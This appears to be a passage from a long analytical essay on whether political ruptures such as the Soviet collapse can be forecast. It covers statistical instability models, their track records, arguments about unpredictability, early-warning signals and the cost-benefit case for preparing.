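This is still useful information. In the table above, an alarm raises the chance of a breakdown from 2 to 7.5 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.5 per cent. If preparing for a breakdown costs a government a fiftieth of what it would lose by being unprepared, it should prepare for the countries with alarms and not for the others. The risk also accumulates over time. At 11 per cent a year, a country has a 44 per cent chance of breaking down within five years and a 69 per cent chance within ten.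 Goldstone and his co-authors estimated almost the same for countries that entered the riskiest tenth, with nearly half breaking down within five years and nearly 70 per cent within ten.

### Whether the model kept its accuracy

The researchers re-estimated the weights using only earlier data, but they had already chosen the four predictors with data that ran to 2003, which weakens the test. Only four of the 21 breakdowns came after 2003. The model put three of those four in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show much.

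In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the model on other periods and found that its accuracy varied substantially. It peaked in 1995–2004, the years of the original test, and the model did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies, did not account for the whole decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar trouble.

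They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, and longer records support this. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2020), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, found that regimes break down more often when a country is poor, its economy is growing slowly or shrinking, and its government is neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. But each of these factors mattered more in some periods than in others, and the overall risk of breakdown rose and fell in long cycles.

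A seemingly small fall in a model's accuracy, from 80 to 70 per cent, cuts the share of alarms in the example that are correct from 7.5 to 4.5 per cent. The people using the model will also notice the decline late, because they need years of new breakdowns to detect it. EIFO's *Breaking point* (2025), a risk report from Denmark's export credit agency, argues that the relative calm of the past quarter-century is over. If so, a model fitted to those years will give probabilities that are too low.

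### Irregular changes of leader

A government planning for the next few months has little use for a model that gives the same warning for years. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) tried to forecast such changes six months ahead using monthly data. A leadership change is irregular if it breaks a country's own rules, through a coup, a revolt, an assassination or a resignation forced by protests. Such a change may do the state little damage. The paper's list of 45 irregular changes between March 2001 and March 2014 includes the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, but also the resignation of a Romanian prime minister over austerity.

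They assumed that only some countries are, for practical purposes, at risk of such a change. Slow-moving facts such as income and repression determine which countries are at risk, and fast-moving ones, such as protests and quarrels inside the government, determine how soon the change comes. This is close to the distinction between preconditions and triggers. They built seven models on these lines and combined them, giving more weight to those that had forecast well and differed from the others. A model of how unrest spreads between neighbouring countries got 68 per cent of the weight, which fits what Mark Beissinger found among the Soviet republics.

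On months it had not used before, the combined model had an 84 per cent chance of ranking a month with an irregular change above a month without one, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. But these events are so rare in any single month that false alarms far outnumbered correct ones. Over the whole period, a low alarm threshold caught 22 of the 44 months with an irregular change and produced 2,199 false alarms. A much higher threshold produced only 77 false alarms but caught four of the 44 months. About half of the alarms at the higher threshold came within six months of an irregular change, so many of the false alarms were off by six months or less.

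The researchers published real forecasts for April to September 2014, which they delivered on 8 May. The table lists the five highest and some from the following year.

| Country | Period | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Apr–Sep 2014 | 28% | No irregular change; voters chose a new president |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Apr–Sep 2014 | 19% | No irregular change |
| Yemen | Apr–Sep 2014 | 10% | Rebels took the capital, but the president stayed |
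| Egypt | Apr–Sep 2014 | 7% | No irregular change |
| Thailand | Apr–Sep 2014 | 6% | The army seized power on 22 May |
| Burkina Faso | Jan–Jun 2015 | 5.8% | No irregular change |
| Egypt | Jan–Jun 2015 | 5.5% | No irregular change |
| Yemen | Jan–Jun 2015 | Ranked 33rd | The president resigned, then fled abroad |

The forecast for Thailand was a modest success. The 6 per cent risk it gave was about six times the average for a six-month period, but a reader could hardly have treated it as a prediction. The Bosnia forecast was not clearly a failure, since a 19 per cent risk should pass without an event about four times out of five. The twenty highest forecasts for 2014 add up to about 1.2 expected events, and Thailand was the clearest case that occurred.

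Two of the countries with the highest forecasts had just lost a leader. Ukraine's president had fled in February 2014, before the forecast period began. Burkina Faso was not in the top twenty for mid-2014. An uprising removed its president that October, and the country then ranked first for early 2015. Turmoil can bring down a second government soon after the first, but a model that depends heavily on reports of protest will often forecast the highest risk when the crisis is already obvious.

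Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) examines the team's mistake over Yemen, which had ranked third in its forecast in mid-2014. The researchers then added data from the 1990s, adjusted the models, and replaced some doubtful estimates of how many Yemenis were shut out of power because of their ethnic group. Yemen ranked near the top only with the old data, the old models and the doubtful estimates together, and changing any one of them made it drop. It therefore fell in the ranking for reasons that had little to do with Yemen, at a time when rebels already held its capital. This shows how much a country's ranking can depend on choices that readers of the forecast never see.

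By 2015 the team was issuing new forecasts every month. Ward and Beger (2017) report that some came out only five days into the period they covered. This helps in fast-moving crises, but not when a government needs several years' warning.

### Forecasts of democratic decline and of deaths in conflict

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden rates how democratic countries are, and for some years it also forecast declines. Its *V-Forecast* sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies, and estimates the chance that a country will drop at least one category within two years. It averages the results of three machine-learning methods, which draw on more than 400 variables.

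About 4 per cent of the cases in the system's data are declines. In test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, it scored 0.45, which is roughly the share of its alarms that were right, averaged over strict and loose alarm levels. Guessing from the base rate would score 0.04. This is far better than the Task Force's 7 per cent, but declines are also easier to forecast, because they are more common and a country just above the boundary between two categories needs only a small deterioration to cross it. *Varieties of Forecasts*, which introduced the system, gives Hungary and Poland as examples. In both countries, elected governments carried out the decline gradually over several years.

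Even the pattern of gradual democratic decline may be changing. Six of the ten countries where V-Dem most recently saw decline begin are in Europe and North America, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* (2026). Models trained on data from earlier decades had few examples of decline in rich, long-established democracies.

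VIEWS, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), still produces forecasts every month, up to three years ahead. Its researchers compared their published forecasts for July 2018 to December 2019 with what happened, and concluded in *ViEWS 2020* that the system was performing well. PRIO (2026) reports that the project tests its models systematically and makes its code public, which lets outsiders check the results.

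PRIO (2025) said that the system's forecasts for 2026 tended to be too low. For Sudan, where the war was worsening, the projected death toll had more than doubled within a month but was still below the roughly 7,200 deaths already recorded there in 2025. A forecast should respond to new fighting, but a projection for the whole of the next year that doubles in a month must depend heavily on the latest news.

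VIEWS also forecasts deaths from conflict, which can be almost unrelated to institutional rupture. Three people died in Moscow during the August coup of 1991, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted that number would have learned nothing from it about whether the Soviet Union would survive.

### From the Arab uprisings to Iran

In early 2011 protesters forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt within a month of each other. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had ruled Tunisia for 23 years and Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt for 29. Muammar Gaddafi, who fell that August, had ruled Libya for almost 42. A forecaster who predicted every year that each of them would last another year would have been right almost every time.

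The Task Force model gave little reason to disagree. Libya fits its description of a full autocracy, the kind of regime with the lowest odds of instability. Egypt and Tunisia held presidential elections that nobody expected the incumbent to lose, which puts them closer to the partial autocracies, with a middling risk. Infant mortality in all three was below the world average. Several Arab governments that survived had much the same profile, so these predictors could not have identified the ones that fell. The army's response mattered more. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) contrasts Egypt, where the army stayed fairly neutral in 2011, with Bahrain, where soldiers and police crushed the protests.

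Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country on 5 August 2024 after weeks of student protests. Beger and his colleagues had given Bangladesh a 3 per cent chance of an irregular change of leader over six months in mid-2014. If that risk had stayed the same, the chance of at least one such change by August 2024 would have been almost half. They gave Greece, Honduras and Russia the same 3 per cent, and none of those countries had an irregular change of leader over the same decade. A 3 per cent forecast can be reasonable without giving anyone a reason to expect a revolution in a particular summer.

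Syria's government collapsed in December 2024, eleven days after rebels began an offensive, as soldiers abandoned their posts. The Task Force's method could not have forecast this because it excludes countries already in an episode of instability, and Syria had been at war since 2011. The exclusion makes sense for a model of how instability starts, but it omits the weakest governments, including some that have survived so long that people no longer expect them to fall.

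Nepal's government fell even faster. Young people marched on 8 September 2025 against corruption and a ban on social media, the police shot at them, and the prime minister resigned the next day. This was an irregular leadership change under Beger's definition, but not necessarily an event under V-Dem's, since a country can lose a prime minister and remain the same type of regime. The Task Force's measure of conflict in neighbouring countries was no help either, because it depends on four neighbours being at war. Nepal borders only India and China, and Bangladesh borders only India and Myanmar.

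In the spring of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that at least one of America's foreign adversaries would change its leader that year. If the question covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and their risks are equal and independent, that is about 6 per cent for each. None of the six changed leader in 2025. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, three days after the forecast period ended. The forecasters were reasonable to put the risk well above zero, but their score is the same as if no leader had been close to losing power.

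In January 2026 Iran's security forces killed large numbers of people while putting down nationwide protests, and on 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A model could have detected the protests from news reports, but it could not have determined from them whether the security forces would obey orders. None of the Task Force's four predictors covers an attack by a foreign power.

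People remember these cases and overlook the correct forecasts, which makes the models look worse than they are. From 1995 to 2004, the Task Force model correctly placed 992 stable country-years outside the riskiest fifth.

### The Soviet Union in 1985

If the Task Force model had existed in 1985, an analyst using it would have put the Soviet Union among the safer countries in the world. The Soviet Union was a repressive one-party state, which the model treats as a full autocracy. Its infant mortality had risen, which alarmed Emmanuel Todd, but was still well below the world average. The Task Force listed three of its neighbours, Afghanistan, Iran and Turkey, as going through episodes of instability, one short of the model's threshold for a dangerous neighbourhood. State discrimination against minorities would have roughly doubled the estimated odds of instability at most.

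Other models would have done no better. V-Dem's system forecasts declines on a scale of regime types, and the Soviet Union was already in the lowest category. Of the three warning signs that Djuve, Knutsen and Wig identified, slow growth was the only one the Soviet Union clearly showed.

By 1989 the Soviet Union fitted the description of a partial autocracy, because voters had elected many of the new Congress's members in real contests but the party still chose the country's leader. If the risk under full autocracy had been 0.5 per cent a year, a figure invented for illustration, multiplying the odds by 6.4 raises it to about 3 per cent. In 1990 the republics' elected leaders were openly fighting Gorbachev for power. If that made the country a partial democracy with factionalism, the risk becomes about 16 per cent. The increase is in the right direction and supports the view that forecasters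 should have raised their estimates during the reforms. The timing is less impressive, because with a two-year lead, data from 1990 produce a forecast for 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The same calculation could also have given a correct warning because of unrest in China, which had almost nothing to do with the Soviet collapse. China joined the Task Force's list of unstable countries in July 1988. If the unrest there counted as a major armed conflict, the Soviet Union then had four neighbours with such conflicts, which multiplies the odds by 22.

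A newer model might suit the Soviet case better. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* uses more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years and separately forecasts coups, popular uprisings, power grabs by sitting leaders and liberalisation begun by rulers themselves. Gorbachev started the last of these, which the Task Force left out whenever it happened peacefully.

All these models assume that the Soviet Union was comparable with the other countries in the data, most of which were much smaller, poorer and weaker. An analyst could have objected that only states with nuclear weapons were a fair comparison. By 1985 the five declared nuclear powers had accumulated about 155 country-years with nuclear weapons, without a collapse.

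That record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true risk of collapse had been 1.9 per cent a year, which adds up to almost 18 per cent over ten years, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of getting through 155 country-years without a collapse. The nuclear record was therefore compatible with a risk close to zero, but also with the 13 per cent that a specialist could have reached in 1985 by thinking about reform.

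The answer also depends on what counts as a breakdown. The Task Force's list of instability episodes includes China's Cultural Revolution from May 1966, less than two years after the country's first nuclear test, and Britain from 1971 because of Northern Ireland. Two of the five nuclear powers had therefore already had an episode of instability, though neither state had dissolved. If the analyst had compared the Soviet Union with states made up of distinct national territories, Pakistan would have been a recent example of a breakup, since it lost more than half its population when Bangladesh broke away in 1971.

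The Soviet collapse in 1991 is limited evidence of how likely today's superpowers are to collapse. The declared nuclear powers have had one collapse in about 440 country-years. Even if those years were independent tests, which they are not, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one collapse in 17,000 country-years to one in 80.

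## The argument that ruptures cannot be forecast

More data on past collapses would make such estimates of risk more precise, but some scholars think that no amount of research would make ruptures predictable. Their argument has four premises:

1. A regime survives or falls according to what people would do if they saw others defy it.
2. Nobody can observe these dispositions, and people may not know their own.
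3. Tiny differences in them decide between calm and collapse.
4. A forecast changes how rulers and their opponents behave.

Proponents of this argument conclude that if all four claims are true, nobody can forecast a rupture. Timur Kuran gave the fullest version in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, part of a symposium on prediction in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Nassim Taleb, Mark Blyth and Robert Jervis reached similar conclusions using different arguments.

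### Hidden dispositions

The best evidence for the first two premises is that people with excellent information and a great deal at stake have been wrong about their own countries. Kuran recounts that on the eve of the French Revolution, Louis XVI regarded the middle class, which was about to lead the revolution, as his strongest support. In early 1917, speaking in Switzerland, Lenin predicted that Russia's revolution would come too late for his generation. In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Demonstrations had already begun, but the CIA thought the Shah's police could easily handle them. The Shah fled 16 months later.

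Kuran picked revolutions that had surprised people, so these cases cannot show how common such surprises are. He compares his selection to medical research on why apparently healthy people die of heart attacks. He accepts that other upheavals, such as long civil wars, develop gradually.

Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote the CIA's internal review of its mistakes over Iran, which he later published in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). The analysts had expected the Shah to use force if the unrest became serious, so they took his restraint as a sign that it was not. By the time events could prove them wrong, it was too late for the correction to help.

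In *System Effects* (1997), Jervis gave a more general reason for such failures. People in politics react to one another, so an observer who knew what each of them wanted still couldn't predict the result. A conscript in Leipzig in October 1989 might not have known whether he would fire on a crowd, because that depended on its size, his officer's orders and what the man next to him did. According to Political Violence at a Glance, Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, similarly thinks nobody can predict whether two particular states will go to war, because even the participants usually can't observe the deciding facts beforehand.

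### Small causes

In Kuran's ten-person societies, a difference in one person's threshold decided whether open opposition stopped at 20 per cent or reached 90. *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions* (Chazel, 2003) summarises the sociologist Renate Mayntz's account of other ways small causes can have large effects. For instance, protest can prompt more protest, and an early choice can close off later ones.

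Taleb, a former options trader, and Blyth, a political economist, published "The Black Swan of Cairo" soon after the Egyptian uprising of 2011. They thought it foolish to blame a weak bridge's collapse on the last truck to cross it, and even more foolish to try to predict which truck that would be. Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility* highlights their central claim that when managers suppress every small disturbance in a system, it becomes extremely fragile even though no risks are visible. Taleb told The Global Observatory that preventing small fires does not prevent big ones, and that suppressing a stock market's small movements makes a crash more likely.

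But if suppression makes a country fragile, anyone who sees a government suppressing all dissent has learned something about its risk. Kuran himself writes in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate, that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences, which at least narrows down the list of countries. Taleb went further in 2015, when he and Gregory Treverton, an American intelligence expert, listed five signs of a fragile state, including centralised government, an undiversified economy and heavy debt, and called Saudi Arabia an easy case. The Saudi monarchy survived the next ten years. This does not refute them, since a fragile state can be lucky, but it makes their claim hard to test. Taleb thinks people can forecast fragility but not triggers, which is a much narrower conclusion than that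 ruptures cannot be forecast.

The bridge comparison also assumes that if one truck does not bring the bridge down, another soon will. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) describes how the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand nearly failed. The procession took a wrong turn, and his car stopped in front of an assassin who had already given up. If Europe's governments would have settled their quarrels before the next crisis, that wrong turn mattered as much as the quarrels. The same reasoning applies to the August coup, because Gorbachev was due to sign the union treaty two days after it began.

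Historians are often reluctant to accept such small causes. Kuran cites psychological research showing that people expect causes to resemble their effects, so a great revolution seems to need a great cause. Marxist historians of 1917 point to the many strikes in the decades before the revolution, although strikes were far rarer in the last of those decades than in the one before.

Sceptics about forecasting can also misjudge the role of chance. Lebow and Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. Logically the two questions have the same answer, but the experts saw much more room for chance when they answered the second. An expert's opinion on whether the Soviet collapse was an accident may therefore depend partly on how the question is worded.

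### Forecasts that change the outcome

Kuran hoped in 1989 that opinion researchers would soon be able to track how close a society was to revolution. He added that announcing that a revolution was close might start it, or might prevent it by alarming the government into acting.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for this. Suppose that the government takes more precautions the more alarming the forecast is, so that after a published forecast of *p* the true chance of collapse is 0.4 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who publishes 40 per cent, which would have been right if it had stayed secret, lowers the true chance to 20 per cent. But one who publishes 27 per cent will be right, because

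0.4 − 0.5 × 0.27 ≈ 0.27.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists as long as people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. That same year, Herbert Simon published a similar proof for election forecasts.

The proof fails if the reaction to a forecast jumps at some threshold. Suppose the government ignores any forecast below 30 per cent, which leaves the true chance at 50 per cent, and acts on any forecast of 30 per cent or more, which cuts the true chance to 10 per cent. Any published forecast would then be wrong. Now suppose instead that a forecast of 30 per cent or more makes officials desert, which raises the true chance from 10 to 90 per cent. A published forecast of either 10 or 90 per cent would be correct, so the forecaster would be choosing the outcome. Bank runs and cascades involve such jumps,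 so the fourth premise matters more for ruptures than for most other political events.

This argument applies only to forecasts that people read and believe. American intelligence estimates were secret, so they could not have frightened Soviet officials into deserting. A leak from the White House group that planned for a Soviet collapse might have done some damage, because those officials would have learned that Washington was no longer counting on Gorbachev.

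### Replies from three sociologists

Randall Collins answered Kuran in the same symposium and offered his own forecast of the Soviet collapse as evidence that prediction is possible. In an essay for the History News Network, he distinguishes two kinds of revolution. In a "tipping point revolution", such as those of the Arab Spring, crowds mobilise until the rulers give way and flee. A state breakdown, such as France in 1789 or Russia in 1917, has long-term causes. Collins says he used the theory of state breakdown to predict the events of 1989 to 1991.

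This distinction limits Kuran's argument, because hidden opinions matter most when crowds bring down the government. A state breakdown leaves records of problems such as debts, unpaid taxes and quarrels among leaders. The Soviet collapse was more like a state breakdown, since it owed more to deserting officials than to crowds.

Collins's own forecast was very imprecise about timing, though. Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, gives its period as the next 30 to 50 years, and the Soviet Union lasted only about 11 more. An even chance of collapse over 40 years works out at 1.7 per cent a year, slightly below the average rate at which countries of all kinds became unstable between 1955 and 2003. That was a bold estimate for the break-up of a superpower, but it would have given a government little reason to expect one in the 1980s.

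Jack Goldstone, who later helped build the Task Force model, thought the surprise of 1989 had been avoidable. In his view, experts on Eastern Europe had the facts and specialists in revolutions knew how to interpret them, but the two groups hardly worked together. He proposed watching for three conditions, which Chazel sets out: the state loses control of its resources and can no longer get people to obey; elites turn away from the state and compete fiercely with one another; and a large part of the population becomes available for protest. A country that goes from none of these conditions to all three has moved towards revolution.

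In 1985 the Soviet Union showed early signs of the first condition at most. By 1990 it showed all three. Republics were withholding payments, Yeltsin and Gorbachev were fighting for power, and huge crowds had marched in several republics. Anyone using Goldstone's list would have had at least a year's warning.

Chazel accepts that such a country is closer to revolution, but objects that this is not enough to predict one, mainly because nobody can be sure that people will mobilise. He concludes that sociologists should explain revolutions and give up predicting them. His objection is fair against a prediction that a revolution will happen, but has much less force against a claim that the risk has risen, which is what Goldstone's conditions support. A better objection is that the third condition is vague, so it is easy to decide after a revolution that the people had been available for protest.

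Charles Tilly took a position between Kuran and Collins. *Charles Tilly's Revolutionary Process Theory* quotes a 1993 passage in which he compared revolutions to traffic jams, which vary in form and severity, grow out of ordinary traffic and happen for many different reasons. He contrasted them with eclipses, which repeat on a precise schedule under conditions that astronomers can fully specify. Nobody can predict which car will cause a jam by braking too hard, but everyone knows that jams are more likely on Friday evening than on Sunday morning.

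Tetlock has used the similar example of an engineer who inspects a house on an unstable hillside. The engineer can rate the danger but cannot predict which day the house will fall.

Both comparisons make ruptures seem a little easier to forecast than they are. Traffic planners observe thousands of jams a week, and engineers know how wet soil behaves and can test it. A specialist on the Soviet Union in 1985 had no earlier superpower collapse to study and could not test the loyalty of the KGB.

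### The date, the hazard, the response and the aftermath

Whether it follows that ruptures cannot be forecast depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. It could be the date of a rupture, the chance of one over some period, what would happen after a given trigger, or what would replace the old institution.

The conclusion largely holds for the date of a rupture. Even someone who knew every citizen's threshold could not have known when the police would humiliate a Tunisian street vendor. The exception is a very short-range forecast made when the people involved face a deadline. The CIA knew when Gorbachev planned to sign the treaty, so it could warn President Bush on 17 August 1991 that the hard-liners were running out of time.

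A forecaster who cannot see people's thresholds can still estimate the hazard, meaning the chance that a cascade starts in a given year. Kuran's three ten-person societies all start with 10 per cent open opposition. Suppose that each year one person, chosen at random, has a bad experience that lowers their threshold by 10 points. In the first society, only the two people with thresholds of 20 can start a cascade, so the hazard in the first year is 20 per cent. In the second it is zero, and in the third, where nine people have thresholds of 20, it is 90 per cent. A forecaster who thought a country equally likely to be any of the three would put its hazard at (20 + 0 + 90)/3, or about 37 per cent. This forecast would be too high for some countries and too low for others, but well calibrated over many of them.

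The calculation needs some idea of how common each kind of society is, which has to come from theory or past cases. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) takes the theoretical approach, simulating Kuran's model on a computer to find out which conditions make cascades more or less likely. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, examines how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. It finds that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Nobody could use this pattern to date the fall of any one of those states, but it does help in estimating the risk at a given age.

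Hidden dispositions and small causes make estimates of the risk of rupture less precise. They also make it unreasonable to put that risk very close to zero for a repressive regime, because public calm is poor evidence of loyalty.

Forecasts of what would follow a trigger have a mixed record. *Modest predictions in history* (2009) describes justifiable historical predictions as limited in scope, based on specific circumstances and known social mechanisms, and stated as likelihoods that hold if nothing else intervenes. The CIA made such a forecast in April 1991, when it correctly judged that a coup might well fail. The agencies also made one when they wrongly expected Gorbachev to use troops as a last resort to save communism in Eastern Europe. The effects of small triggers are the hardest to judge. Dozens of Tunisians had set themselves on fire before one such act led to a revolution. Forecasts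 that depend on a trigger are also hard to score because most of the triggers never happen.

Forecasters can sometimes identify the pieces into which a state will break, but they are much worse at predicting who will rule them. The Soviet Union split along the existing borders of its republics. In Iran, Kuran notes, the crowds that marched against the Shah included clerics, communists, industrialists, bazaar merchants, and women with and without the chador. Many of them stood to lose a great deal under a theocracy. An observer who knew that the Shah would fall could not have concluded from that alone which of these groups would win.

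Extrapolating long-term trends does not overcome these limits. *Large predictions in history* (2013) gives the example of dry southern Utah, where population growth makes severe water shortages likely within a few decades, but doubts that the same method works for large historical changes. The CIA's forecast of slower Soviet growth was much like the Utah prediction, and it did not settle whether the state would survive.

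### Early-warning signals

Some scientists hope to detect an approaching rupture without knowing anyone's private opinions. They expect a system close to a tipping point to recover more slowly from small shocks, a pattern they call *critical slowing down*. Scheffer and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention in a 2009 article in *Nature*.

Suppose that open opposition to a government has a normal level, and let *d* be the gap between this week's level and the normal one. Each week a share *k* of the gap remains, and some random new disturbance *e* arrives:

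*d* next week = *k* × *d* this week + *e*.

In a model like Kuran's, *k* is the number of extra people who protest next week because one extra person protested this week. Suppose an accident adds 8 percentage points to the share of people protesting. If *k* is 0.5, 4 of those points remain after one week, 2 after two and 1 after three. If *k* is 0.9, nearly 6 remain after three weeks. If *k* is 1, the increase never fades, and if *k* is above 1, it grows into a cascade without any further push.

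As *k* approaches 1, an outsider should see two changes. Each week's level becomes more like the previous week's, and the ups and downs get larger. If *V* is the variance of *d*, a measure of the size of its fluctuations, then in a steady state *V* = *k*² × *V* + the variance of *e*, which gives

*V* = (variance of *e*) / (1 − *k*²).

| *k* | Weeks for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance of *d* if the variance of *e* is 1 |
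|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

This works in some natural systems. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues slowly added predatory fish to a North American lake and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. In 2011 they reported that warning signals had appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

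The results for human societies are less convincing. In 2016 the archaeologist Sean Downey and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to estimate the populations of nine regions of Neolithic Europe, and in seven of them found both signals before the population collapsed. Scheffer and colleagues found similar slowing in the building records of Pueblo societies in the American Southwest before several of their major upheavals. But Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found no slowing before crashes in American and European stock markets. Prices did become more variable before the crashes, but they also do so in many periods when no crash follows.

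Looking only at societies that collapsed can make warning signals seem more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings demonstrated this in 2012 with simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point. A few collapsed anyway, by chance, and these often showed apparent warning signals because a run of chance declines looks like slow recovery from a disturbance. All nine regions in the Neolithic study had collapsed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the same signals appear in societies that do not collapse.

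If the police in a modern state break up every protest within an hour, the records will show a fast recovery however long the protests would otherwise have lasted. This is Taleb and Blyth's point about suppressed volatility, and it means the signals may be weakest in the regimes with the most hidden opposition. When censorship ends, newspapers report more protests, and the figures become more variable even if nothing else has changed. The method also depends on the system drifting gradually towards its tipping point, so it would miss a rupture caused by a ruler's sudden decision or an attack from abroad.

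There is rarely enough data either. Five years of monthly figures give 60 observations. If *k* is 0.5, the typical error in estimating it from 60 observations is about 0.11. Even if *k* really rose to 0.7 over the next five years, chance could easily explain the difference between the two estimates. The Soviet army called up conscripts twice a year, so five years of its records contained only ten observations, far too few to detect a slower recovery. An analyst would have learned more from the number of missing recruits.

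## Preparing for a rupture without knowing its date

A government that cannot predict when a rupture will come can still plan how it would respond. The first Bush administration tried to do this for the Soviet Union two years before the August coup.

### What Washington had ready in 1991

On 18 July 1989 Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, sent President Bush a memorandum called "Thinking About the Unthinkable". At a 1999 conference summarised in the CIA's *US Intelligence and the End of the Cold War*, Gates recalled writing that the odds of unrest, political turmoil or official violence in the Soviet Union within "the next year or two" were growing. That autumn, with Bush's approval, the White House set up its secret group to plan for a Soviet collapse. Condoleezza Rice, the White House's Soviet specialist, began a number of studies in September, according to *Briefing Materials*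 (Martin, 2000), a timeline prepared for an oral history interview with Gates.

In the same month, Bush signed the directive that assumed the Soviet leadership would stay in place. The two decisions were compatible, because preparing for a collapse does not require expecting one. Gates did not expect one either. According to The New York Review of Books, he admits in his memoir that the Soviet breakdown amazed him.

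The studies seem to have had little effect on the most senior officials. In Martin's timeline, Bush's inner circle of eight did not debate what a Soviet collapse would mean until 5 September 1991, two weeks after the coup failed. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, argued that a break-up would be good for the United States, while James Baker, the secretary of state, thought so only if it was peaceful. They could have had this argument in 1989. Gates had also suggested a precaution that would have taken very little effort. In July 1990 he urged Bush to "depersonalize" American support for reform by reaching out to reformers other than Gorbachev, but Bush stayed close to Gorbachev until the end.

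The meeting of 5 September produced a decision to propose further cuts in nuclear weapons. Three weeks later Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and within days Gorbachev replied with similar cuts. Rice's studies may have helped the White House move this fast, but the coup was probably reason enough.

Much of the rest was improvised. In November 1991 the Harvard study *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) examined how to control the nuclear arsenal of a disintegrating Soviet Union. That month, after a broader plan for $1 billion in aid had failed in Congress, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar wrote the act that set up a programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons (*History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*). The act let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million from its existing budget, and Congress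 passed it before the Soviet Union formally ended.

Even so, the money came too late for the most dangerous stage. Blair (1992) feared that "renegades" might steal, capture or buy nuclear weapons, especially because thousands of small warheads were returning to Russia. The army had moved the last of these out of Ukraine by May 1992, before much American help arrived. No theft of a complete warhead has come to light, but Russian soldiers deserve most of the credit.

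The programme did better with the long-range weapons, which took years to dismantle. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, Kazakhstan gave up its last nuclear weapons in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996. The table gives some totals from the agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

| | At the start | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target |
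|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |

The warhead total stopped at 7,616 because Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency gives the same figure in a later account covering more than 25 years. The programme was cheap by military standards. The Obama administration requested $519.1 million for it for 2013, and about $880 million for all such work in the former Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

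Washington was much less ready for what happened to ordinary people. In November 1991 the intelligence agencies wrote an estimate of whether civil disorder could be managed that winter. According to the CIA collection that Fischer edited, the worst predictions, of widespread famine and civil war, proved wrong, although there were smaller wars in Tajikistan, Georgia and Moldova. The damage in Russia was slower. Measured output fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998, and male life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Western governments sent food and lent a great deal of money, but they had no plan for a health crisis on this scale.

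### When preparation is worth its cost

Suppose that a rupture would cost a government 20, in whatever unit it likes, and that preparing costs 1 and halves the loss. Let *p* be the chance of a rupture while the preparations last. Preparing is worthwhile when

1 + 10*p* < 20*p*, which means when *p* is above 10 per cent.

If the hazard is 2 per cent a year and the preparations last ten years, *p* is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent, so the government should prepare. The table shows how wrong the estimate could be without changing the decision.

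| Hazard per year | Chance over ten years | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 1.0 | about 0 |
| 2% | 18.3% | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 4.0 | +3.0 |

Two advisers who put the hazard of rupture at 2 and 5 per cent disagree strongly about the country but should give the same advice. Neither needs to predict the date, because a rupture in the second year counts the same as one in the ninth. The specialist who in 1985 put the chance of collapse within ten years at 13 per cent could have recommended preparing for it while still expecting the Soviet Union to survive.

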